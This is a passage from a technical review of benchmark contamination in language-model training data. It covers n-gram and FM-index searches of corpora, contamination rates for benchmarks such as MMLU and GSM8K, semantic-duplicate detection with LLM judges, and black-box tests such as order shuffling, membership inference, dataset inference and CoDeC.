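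This example uses an invented question: "A baker sells 12 loaves an hour and opens at 7 in the morning. How many loaves has she sold by noon?" The question is 100 characters long. A full 50-character piece can start at any of its first 13 words, and the question contains ten runs of 13 consecutive words. The example assumes that the corpus contains one near-copy, which differs in a single detail.

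| Change in the copy | 50-character pieces found | Overlap score | Label | 13-word runs found |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| "noon" becomes "one" | 11 of 13 | 85% | Dirty | 9 of 10 |
| "12" becomes "15" | 9 of 13 | 69% | Suspicious | 6 of 10 |
| "7" becomes "8" | 2 of 13 | 15% | Clean | 0 of 10 |

A change near the middle has the largest effect because it falls inside almost every piece. A rule requiring only eight matching words would catch all three copies. Each change also alters the correct answer, but none of these scores would reflect that.

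The overlap score adds up matches from the whole corpus, so a question can count as dirty when its pieces appear on different pages and no single page contains most of it. Ruling this out requires retrieving the matching documents.

### Searching billions of documents

Comparing every question with every document would take far too long. One solution is to put the questions in a fast lookup structure and read through the corpus once. This suits a developer who wants to remove a fixed list of benchmarks, but every new benchmark requires another pass. The alternative is to index the corpus itself, which takes more work at the start but makes each later search quick.

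A Bloom filter can hold a benchmark's n-grams in very little memory. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions map each benchmark n-gram to positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 1. To check an n-gram from the corpus, the program applies the same functions and looks at the bits in the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the n-gram is certainly not in the benchmark. If all are 1, it probably is, although other n-grams may have set the same bits. Gowtham and colleagues use a Bloom filter for a similar task, removing repeated paragraphs.

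A larger filter produces fewer false matches. With ten bits per stored n-gram, about 0.8% of unrelated n-grams match falsely, which would produce billions of false matches in a corpus of a trillion tokens. With sixty bits, the rate falls to about one in three trillion, and the filter for a million benchmark n-grams still takes only 7.5 megabytes.

A suffix array is an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The two endings that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so a program can find both by repeatedly halving the list. In a text of a trillion characters, this takes about 40 steps. The disadvantage is the size of the index. Each position takes about five bytes to store, so the index and the text together are about six times as large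 as the text alone.

The FM-index, which *Infini-gram mini* uses, is much smaller. For each ending in the sorted list, it stores the character just before it in the text. These characters compress well because similar passages tend to have the same character before them. The index also keeps only one in 32 entries of the suffix array and recalculates the others when needed. It takes up 44% as much space as the original text and can be used to reconstruct that text.

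A search of an FM-index works backwards from the last character of the search string. To find "ana" in "banana", the program starts with the three endings that begin with "a". Two of them have an "n" before them, so "na" occurs twice. Both of those have an "a" before them, so "ana" also occurs twice. The number of steps depends on the length of the search string, not the corpus. Counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character string in 17 terabytes of text takes about 25 seconds.

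Indexing 46 terabytes took the equivalent of 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, or 19 hours on 75 such machines. The developers estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. Retrieving documents is slower than counting because the program has to rebuild the text one character at a time. The index is also inefficient for finding documents that contain two phrases, such as a question and its answer.

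### What the searches found

The 46 terabytes consist of the Pile, a corpus with text up to 2020; DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection from about a decade of Common Crawl; and three snapshots from January to March 2025. The developers searched them for 24 benchmarks, using a random sample of 1,000 items from the larger ones. For MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, 27.7% of the questions were dirty in DCLM-baseline and 13.5% were dirty in the January 2025 snapshot.

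Infini-gram mini has since indexed 83 terabytes, and its public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, covers six snapshots from 2025. The table shows the percentage of dirty items for some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Single 2025 snapshots, lowest to highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0 to 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1 to 11.9 |
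| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 to 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 to 74.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 to 40.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The bulletin's MMLU figure for DCLM-baseline is 28.4%, slightly higher than the original paper's 27.7%. The difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 2.8 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 questions. Likewise, finding no dirty questions in a sample of 1,000 from WinoGrande only shows that fewer than about 0.3% of the benchmark's questions are dirty in that corpus.

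DCLM-baseline probably has higher rates than a single snapshot because it draws on many years of crawls. Its quality filter may also contribute. According to Gowtham and colleagues, the filter learned to recognise good text from instruction data and a set of questions and answers. If it therefore favours question-and-answer pages, it would raise the factor *k*, the number of training copies that leaked items yield relative to clean documents.

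A benchmark's dirty share can change abruptly between snapshots. For GSM8K, it was 0.7% in one snapshot, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. The share for MGSM, which is derived from GSM8K, rose and fell in the same way. A few pages that reproduce much of the dataset could cause such a jump. *Infini-gram mini* traced most of the GSM8K matches in the January snapshot to a single derived dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

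One clean snapshot is therefore weak evidence that a corpus built from dozens of snapshots is clean. Before filtering, such a corpus contains every question that leaked into any of its snapshots. Rates for small benchmarks can fluctuate even more easily. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so its 40% rate is only 12 questions, which could all be on the same page.

### Few documents, many questions

Gowtham and colleagues found a rate of about 4 documents per million, which they call negligible relative to the size of the corpus. But a corpus with that rate could still contain more than a quarter of MMLU.

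MMLU accounted for 117 of the 243 matching documents and for 322 contaminated test items. The search covered 62 million documents, which contain about 60 billion tokens. DCLM-baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, or 63 times as many. At the same rate, it would have about 7,400 documents with MMLU questions and 20,000 copies of individual questions. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so this would average more than one copy per question.

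Let *λ* be the average number of copies per question. If copies fell on questions at random, the share of questions with at least one copy would be

1 − *e*^(−*λ*).

If 20,000 copies were spread at random over 14,000 questions, about 76% of the questions would appear at least once. Real copies are concentrated on certain questions, so the actual share should be lower, but it could easily reach 28%. The 322 items found in the 62 million documents themselves are about 2.3% of the MMLU test set.

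The share of benchmark questions found in a corpus depends heavily on how much text is searched. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* searched a sample of at most a million DCLM documents and found that 0.64% of MMLU items and 0.08% of ARC-Challenge items shared a 13-gram with the text. The full search of DCLM-baseline found about 28% of MMLU items and 34% of ARC-Challenge items, even though it required a much larger overlap.

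Because so few documents are flagged, deleting all of them removes almost no training data. Even if nine out of ten flags were false, removing 40 documents per million would be harmless. False matches matter much more when reporting how much of a benchmark has leaked.

### What a match can mean

Reading-comprehension benchmarks give the model a passage and ask questions about it. For these, *Infini-gram mini* searched for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so its 40% match rate mainly shows that DCLM-baseline contains much of the same Wikipedia text, not that 40% of SQuAD's questions have leaked.

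BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about passages, has the same problem. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* found matches for 11.25% of its items in a sample of FineWeb-Edu, the highest share among the 12 benchmarks. But the model receives the passage during the test anyway, and a match on the passage doesn't reveal whether the answer is yes or no.

For ordinary questions, it matters whether the correct answer appears in the corpus along with the question. *Infini-gram mini* used GPT-4o mini to classify all the dirty items.

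| Found in the corpus | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 snapshot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text that happens to match | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The share of items without an answer is probably too high, because for each item the model was given only about 850 characters of text around the rarest matching piece. It would have missed an answer key at the bottom of a long page, or an answer on another page that quotes the same question.

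Some copies have wrong answers. The Hugging Face dataset that accounts for most of the GSM8K matches contains deliberate errors in its solutions, because it is meant to test whether models can detect mistakes. Other copies come from blog posts that quote a question as an example, or from websites that published the question before the benchmark existed. Removing copies of the benchmark's own files would leave all of these in the corpus.

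Short questions produce most of the accidental matches. "Where do you buy vegetables?", from the benchmark CommonsenseQA, matched a list of unrelated sentences. A 13-gram rule can never match such a question, because it contains fewer than 13 words. Searching for the question together with its answer options solves both problems if the copy in the corpus includes the options in the same order and format.

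An exact search misses many real copies because their formatting differs. It treats uppercase and lowercase letters as different, and curly quotation marks as different from straight ones. Formulas can appear in several notations, and quiz sites sometimes reorder the answer options. Converting the questions and the corpus to lowercase, removing punctuation and reducing all spacing to single spaces before the search eliminates most of these differences. It doesn't help with translations, which share almost no strings with the original.

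### How the threshold changes the count

Lowering the threshold for *Infini-gram mini*'s overlap score from 80% to 20% has very different effects on different benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Corpus | Items with at least 20% overlap | Items with at least 80% overlap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU | DCLM-baseline | 41.9% | 27.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | DCLM-baseline | 34.5% | 34.1% |
| HellaSwag | DCLM-baseline | 34.1% | 0.0% |
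| BIG-Bench Hard | January 2025 snapshot | 37.1% | 1.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | January 2025 snapshot | 21.4% | 0.0% |

ARC-Challenge questions are usually either present in full or absent, so the threshold hardly matters. For HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the best continuation of a text, the measured contamination ranges from none to a third of the items, depending on the threshold. Many of its items begin with text from the how-to site WikiHow, and the partial matches may come from the original articles.

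Questions written after a corpus was complete can show how many partial matches are accidental. The Pile dates from 2020, before the questions in LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) were written. Of 1,761 items from these two benchmarks, five had at least 20% overlap with the Pile and none reached 80%.

Accidental matches therefore seem to be rare for long, specific questions, even at the lower threshold. In the January 2025 snapshot, 188 of 880 LiveCodeBench problems had a partial match, compared with two in the Pile. Most of the additional matches are probably real copies of parts of the problems, and a report that counted only dirty items would leave them out. The control questions should be about as long as those under study, since short ones match by accident more often.

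Older audits used other rules. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that OpenAI flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks when it evaluated GPT-3. Such a figure is weak evidence of how many answers a model could have memorised unless the rule distinguishes matches to questions from matches to passages.

### Searching for reworded questions

Searches for copied wording also miss reworded questions, and rewriting is becoming a standard way to produce training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 486 billion tokens in which a model rewrote web pages as tutorials, tables, mathematics problems and FAQs. This kind of rewriting may change the wording of a leaked question.

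Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates in the data for Olmo 3, the open model whose filtering is described in the first section. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, which is used to train a pretrained model to follow instructions and solve problems. Together these came to about 260 gigabytes.

The researchers first used a model to convert every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. This took about two days on eight graphics processors. For each benchmark item, they then ranked the training texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

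Very similar texts may still pose different tasks. So for two programming benchmarks, the team took up to 100 close matches per item from each of five training datasets and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge them. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then reviewed the pairs that Flash had accepted.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of beginner Python exercises, had at least one duplicate. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, where easier problems were more likely to have one. The team found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries for models to solve.

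The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids, in the data for reinforcement learning. This is the last stage of training, in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. A string search that covers this stage can find the copies without embeddings. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

### The judge's errors

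The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge identified at least 96% of the duplicates that posed the same task, whether or not the wording matched. When the training text posed a more general task that included the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It also labelled up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates, depending on the category.

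Spiesberger and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, partly because the judge misses duplicates more often than it wrongly accepts unrelated pairs. The share of problems with a duplicate is less certain to be a lower bound, because one false positive among hundreds of matches is enough to count a problem. The first judge labeled 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. If its errors were independent, checking 100 unrelated matches per problem would produce at least one false duplicate for 99% of problems.

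The second judge presumably removed most of these errors, but even a low false-positive rate would matter at this scale. With 468 CodeForces problems and 100 matches from each of five datasets, the search produced up to 234,000 pairs, of which the judges confirmed 1,150. If the two judges together wrongly confirmed 0.1% of the pairs, those errors would make up about a fifth of the confirmed pairs. A validation set of 190 pairs is far too small to rule out such a rate.

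For MBPP this hardly matters, because 90% of its problems had a duplicate as their closest match. For CodeForces, the figure was only 28%, and it rose towards 76% as the judges examined more matches per problem. Some of that rise must be real, but accumulated errors could produce a similar one. On the other hand, the team searched only 1% of the pretraining data, and a larger search would find more duplicates.

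The team also trained two smaller models to recognise duplicates, as possible filters for corpora. The one for MBPP had a precision of 97.7% on test data in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. It found 89.3% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the other pairs. If duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 texts and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 5%.

### What counts as a duplicate

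The study counts a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve its task is enough to solve the test problem. This includes problems that look different but have the same solution. The second judge was told to use a broader standard, which also includes text that provides "significant algorithmic insight required to solve a major part" of the problem. A language model sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by how the two texts were related.

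| Relation to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nearly the same wording | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary task | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

If only copies, paraphrases and translations counted as duplicates, 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs would still be duplicates. The share of problems affected would also fall, but by less if many problems have duplicates of several kinds.

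One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. The search matched it with a request for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same method solves both, but a programmer first has to notice that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1. Another exercise is to calculate the volume of a sphere, and its match is one line of code containing the standard formula.

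Matches like these make the 100% for MBPP unsurprising. Any large collection of programming tutorials should cover every beginner exercise in this sense. The broad definition is still useful for judging whether a high score shows that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, but it is misleading as a measure of how many test questions have leaked.

The definition also largely explains why standard filters perform poorly, since a filter that looks for copied wording can't be expected to find a different problem with the same algorithm. Spiesberger and colleagues applied seven published or standard methods to the confirmed pairs. The best, GPT-4's 50-character rule, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All seven together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

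But the filters also missed some near-copies. Near-copies make up 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs, so the filters caught at most 71% of them, even if everything they removed was a near-copy. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the filters because the Olmo team had already cleaned the data, which may have removed the copies that were easiest to find.

### The estimated rate of 4 in 10,000

To choose a realistic dose for an experiment, the team estimated how common semantic duplicates are. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates. That means about 0.04% of training texts, or 4 in 10,000, duplicate any given MBPP problem.

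This rate depends heavily on the definition and the benchmark. MBPP's test set has 257 problems. If 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicated each problem, and no text duplicated more than one, about a tenth of all training texts would duplicate an MBPP problem. The narrower definition would reduce the rate per problem to roughly 1.2 in 10,000. For CodeForces, the search found only a few duplicates per problem among about 350 million texts, although it examined only the closest matches.

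The researchers then applied the MBPP rate to MuSR. They split its 250 mysteries in half and wrote four duplicates of each mystery in one half, keeping the answer and the reasoning but changing the story and some of the clues. The 500 duplicates replaced 5% of a set of 10,000 training examples. Each mystery's four duplicates made up 0.04% of the set, and the total reached 5% because all 125 mysteries in that half had duplicates at once.

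Three models were trained on this mixture for ten epochs, or passes through the data. For comparison, the same models were also trained on only the clean examples. The table shows their accuracy on the other half of MuSR, whose mysteries had no duplicates in the training data.

| Model | Clean training data | With duplicates | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
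| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

The team calls this shallow generalisation, meaning that training on duplicates of some questions improves a model's answers to other questions from the same benchmark, but not its answers on related benchmarks. The evidence that the improvement doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. The team tested this on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored close to chance there whether or not it had trained on duplicates, and Qwen3 improved slightly.

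The gain of 10 to 11 points is clear for the two Qwen models but less clear for Olmo 3. After five epochs, the two versions of Olmo 3 were about equally accurate on these mysteries. Part of the later difference arose because the version trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The rate of 4 in 10,000 also makes the dose look more realistic than it was. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, and the artificial ones were closer to the originals than most of the natural duplicates of MBPP were. The model was also trained on each artificial duplicate ten times, once per epoch.

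The experiment doesn't establish that duplication caused the gain. The mysteries in the test half had no duplicates, so the models must have learned something about this type of puzzle. New mysteries unrelated to any test item might have helped just as much, but none of the training sets included them. The team found that the training texts most similar to MuSR had almost no effect, but those texts weren't mysteries of this kind.

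Other experiments in the study used larger doses, training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half a benchmark without diluting them.

| Benchmark | Training data | Gain on the duplicated half (points) | Gain on the other half (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| MuSR | Reworded, three versions | 19.7 to 21.5 | 20.0 to 21.9 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, four versions | −8.9 to 2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 |
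| MBPP | Exact copies | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| MBPP | Reworded | 8.7 | 7.2 |

Reworded puzzles didn't help much with ZebraLogic, and one version made the model worse. Reworded MBPP exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned something more general than MBPP. The MuSR results therefore don't necessarily apply to other benchmarks.

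### Carrying out an audit

The cheapest checks should come first, since they find the clearest cases and provide examples for testing the others.

1. Record the version of the benchmark and the test set used. Store questions, answer options, answers and passages separately, so that a match on one doesn't count as a match on another.
2. List every dataset that the model trains on, including post-training data, and note how often the training mix repeats each document.
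3. Convert the benchmark and the corpus to the same format, then measure the search's sensitivity with seeded copies, including reformatted, shortened and translated ones.
4. Run the same search with questions written after the corpus was complete. Any matches show how often the rule produces accidental ones.
5. Search the whole corpus for shared strings. Save the matching documents as well as the scores, because the scores don't show whether the pieces came from one page or several.
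6. Read the matches, or a random sample if there are too many. Record whether each contains the correct answer, a wrong answer, no answer or only a source passage.
7. Search for rewordings and translations with embeddings, using a random sample if the corpus is too large. Have people check enough of the judge's decisions to estimate false positives per question, not just per pair.
8. Remove the affected documents if training hasn't started, and search the final mix again. If the model has already trained on them, keep a list of the affected questions for analysing its score.

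The report should describe the matching rule precisely enough for someone else to repeat the search, including the length of the pieces of text compared, the threshold for a match and any changes made to the format. It should also state how much text was searched and which stage of the pipeline it came from. The results should include the number of affected documents per million and the share of benchmark questions affected, with separate figures for questions that appear with their answers.

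If the search finds nothing, the report should also include the results for the seeded copies. For reworded questions, it should define what counts as a duplicate, show several borderline examples, and count paraphrases separately from problems that only share a method.

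## Testing a model for leaked benchmarks when its corpus is closed

Most developers keep their training corpora private, so outsiders can't search them for benchmark questions and have to test the finished model. The tests compare how the model responds to the benchmark with how it responds to something it hasn't seen, such as the same questions in a different order or new questions of the same kind. The result is only meaningful if a model that never trained on the benchmark would respond to both the same way.

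Most of the tests need the probability that the model assigns to each token of a given text. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with public weights, but many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the probabilities.

### Shuffling the questions

Benchmarks usually circulate as files with the questions in a fixed order, and a model that trains on several copies of a file may learn which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

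1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions and repeat the calculation many times.
3. Count how many shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one.

If the model has never seen the file and the published order is arbitrary, the published version is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled versions. With 99 shuffles, it has a 1% chance of coming first. Very small p-values would require an impractical number of shuffles, so the researchers also developed a faster version of the test. It divides the file into about 50 blocks, shuffles the questions within each block, and tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to the average shuffled one.

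To see how many copies the test needs, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens that included ten test sets. The sets inserted at least ten times gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. The three inserted once gave 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, which is no evidence that the model was trained on them. In another experiment, the test detected some sets with two copies, but it generally needed about four.

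The order test can miss a large leak if the questions were scattered across quiz sites and blog posts, because the model had no fixed order to memorize. *Infini-gram mini* found about 13% of MMLU's questions in the Pile, but the order test on MMLU gave a p-value of 0.36 for Pythia-1.4B, which was trained on the Pile.

The test can also give false positives if the published order isn't arbitrary, for instance if similar questions are grouped together. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test flagged them for models that couldn't have trained on them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports contamination with several multilingual benchmarks in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. One of these benchmarks, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage, so even an uncontaminated model might assign a higher probability to an order that keeps them together.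 The test didn't flag the base version of Gemma, which is some evidence against that explanation.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest method flags a text if the model predicts it unusually well. Some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, so later methods try to adjust for difficulty. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Another method divides the model's perplexity on the text by the text's compressed file size. Others compare the model's predictions on the text with its predictions on a slightly altered copy, or with a second model's predictions on the same text.

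Much of the apparent success of these methods came from flawed comparisons. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examined a test collection in which the seen texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2023 and the unseen ones were newer. Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 on it, meaning that it ranked a random seen text above a random unseen one about 70% of the time. When both groups came from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5, the level expected by chance.

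The researchers then replaced the articles the model had trained on with older ones it had not. The AUC was still 0.7, so Min-K% had been detecting the age of the articles rather than whether the model had trained on them.

Even a method that correctly detects signs of training may not identify which text the model trained on. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such methods often flag unseen examples that closely resemble training examples. They could therefore flag a benchmark question because the model trained on a similar exercise.

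### Pooling weak signals

Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a whole collection of texts. Suppose a score ranks a seen text above an unseen one only 55% of the time. The score is almost useless for judging a single text, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, the averages of 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts will differ by about four standard errors.

The version by Maini and colleagues works as follows:

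1. Collect the suspect texts and a comparable set that the model can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts.
2. Calculate 52 membership scores for every text.
3. Use half of each set to learn which combination of scores best separates the two.
4. Apply that combination to the other half, and test whether the average scores differ.

With 1,000 texts on each side, this test detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile. It raised no false alarms when both sides came from unseen text. However, the usual p-value threshold of 0.1 allows up to one false alarm in ten even when every assumption holds.

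For an existing benchmark, it is hard to find comparable text that the tested model has not seen. Post-hoc dataset inference therefore trains a small model on part of the benchmark and uses it to generate new endings for the rest. One classifier learns to distinguish real endings from synthetic ones using only their text, and a second also uses the tested model's membership scores. If the second classifier performs better, this is treated as evidence that the tested model was trained on the benchmark.

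Both versions assume that most of the suspect texts were in the training data. If only 28% of a benchmark's questions leaked, roughly the share of MMLU that *Infini-gram mini* found in DCLM-baseline, the difference of four standard errors shrinks to about 1.1. Getting back to four would take nearly 13 times as many questions.

### Adding examples from the same benchmark

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, uses the fact that models can learn from examples in a prompt. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, first measure the average log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of a benchmark item. They then put another item from the same benchmark in front of it and measure again. For item *x*, the change is

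Δ(*x*) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it.

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative, meaning the example made the prediction worse. An example usually helps a model that hasn't seen the benchmark, because it shows the format, vocabulary and typical subject matter. A model that trained on the benchmark already knows these, and the example may disrupt what it has memorised.

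Scores above 80% suggest contamination. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, particularly when their items are so varied that one gives little information about the next. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. In their tests on models with known training data, the scores separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%.

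CoDeC doesn't show which questions the model saw. After the researchers trained a model on some MMLU questions, CoDeC's score was also high on MMLU questions the model had never seen. This matters because many developers openly train on a benchmark's training questions and reserve its test questions for evaluation.

### Freshly written questions

Another approach is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's accuracy on the old and new sets. This needs only the model's answers. It tests whether the score is inflated rather than whether the questions were in the corpus, so it can't detect a leak that had no effect on accuracy.

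The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones. Testing several models helps check this, because harder questions should lower all of their scores, while a leak should produce an unusually large drop in the affected model. The method also needs many questions. With 1,000 in each set and an accuracy of about 80%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 3.5 percentage points. If 28% of the old questions had leaked and the model did ten points better on those, the expected difference would be only 2.8 points.

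### Three methods in realistic audits

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both kinds of dataset inference and CoDeC on 25 models whose training data is at least partly known. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%), counting inconclusive CoDeC results as wrong.

| Models and data | Dataset inference | Post-hoc dataset inference | CoDeC |
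|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia, four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, two benchmarks | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, three training datasets | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

Dataset inference worked well for Pythia with 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile and a closely matched unseen set. It failed only on web pages from Common Crawl, where it missed the training data at all four model sizes. CoDeC flagged every set, seen or unseen, so it was right exactly half the time.

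The OLMo 2 models had trained on the training questions of GSM8K but not on its test questions. They had not trained on either part of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Answering "no, the model did not train on these questions" every time would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, more often than either dataset inference or CoDeC. Post-hoc dataset inference could not run on GSM8K's test set, which was too small at about 1,300 questions. It answered "no" in all but one of the remaining 15 cases.

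Dataset inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks, although the models had been trained only on those of GSM8K. The researchers suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty, style or construction. Pooling many questions makes such differences easier to detect, just as it does traces of training. If the training questions were slightly easier, and one scored higher than a test question 55% of the time, 1,000 of each would again produce a difference of four standard errors.

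CoDeC failed for the opposite reason, because it responds to what a benchmark's training and test sets have in common. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it flagged GSM8K's test questions, which the model hadn't trained on, but not the training questions, which it had.

The post-hoc method performed poorly because its synthetic endings were too easy to recognise. Trained on only 2,000 documents, the classifier could distinguish real from synthetic text with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90 without using the tested model. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly all of each part of the Pile, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

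Dataset inference also had problems with more specialised models. It detected training on one medical benchmark in four of seven models, and on the other in none. For the Polish models, whose datasets shrank to between 1,150 and 1,600 examples after matching, it often missed training that had taken place. It also flagged one dataset for base models that hadn't trained on it.

The researchers also tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, whose training data is largely undisclosed. Dataset inference flagged GSM8K's training questions for every model family except Google's Gemma 3. This comparison is more informative than any single flag because the differences between training and test questions were the same for every model, but it doesn't show whether any of them were trained on the test questions.

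### Audits without token probabilities

Two 2025 papers adapt dataset inference to models that return only text. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* fine-tunes the model on part of a dataset and measures how much its answers to the rest change. The change is larger if the model had already trained on the dataset. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* describes a method that works only if the model trained on at least half of the samples, and many benchmark leaks would not meet that condition.

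*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of CoDeC that needs only the next token. The model continues a document from a chosen point, with and without three similar documents from the same collection in its prompt. The extra documents sometimes turn a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse. The score is the share of these changes that make the prediction wrong.

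Only about 10% of positions change, so the method concentrates on those whose preceding words also occur in the added documents. Testing 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests to the model. On 11 open models, the scores separated seen from unseen collections with an AUC of 0.95, close to CoDeC's 0.96.

The unseen collections were mostly newer than the seen ones, which could have inflated this result. A simple classifier that didn't use the models separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.72. The researchers therefore fine-tuned 14 models on randomly chosen collections, producing 56 versions, so that age and style couldn't explain the results. The method's AUC on these versions was 0.86, compared with 0.95 for CoDeC. This is good evidence that both methods detect exposure to a collection, although fine-tuning on a few small collections probably leaves stronger traces than pretraining does.

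The method gave no clear result on the five commercial models that the team tested through their providers' interfaces. Two Claude models usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, which made their scores meaningless. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, Wikipedia articles scored between 0.42 and 0.58, while Reddit posts from 2026 scored between 0.46 and 0.48. These models almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, so the test should have separated the articles from the posts. Lau and colleagues suggest that capable models predict familiar text so well without help that extra documents rarely change their predictions.

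The new method lets auditors test some models without token probabilities, but it doesn't solve the problems that Zarzecki and colleagues found. It compares whole collections, and the researchers say it is unsuitable for closely matched training and test sets.

### Can membership inference prove training?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that these methods can't prove that a developer used a particular text. A proof requires a low false-positive rate, the chance that the test would flag the text if the model had trained on all the same data except that text. Measuring that rate directly would require retraining the model many times without the text. Outsiders don't have the rest of the data, and the retraining would be prohibitively expensive.

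The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model wasn't trained on. Texts from after the model's training cutoff are certain to qualify, but they differ in subject and style. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source months earlier, in which case the model was trained on neither group.

Unpublished drafts avoid some of these problems but create another, because publishing a text changes what other people write, and a model can learn about the text from their writing. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list of names. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to the rejected names, because the web is full of articles about him.

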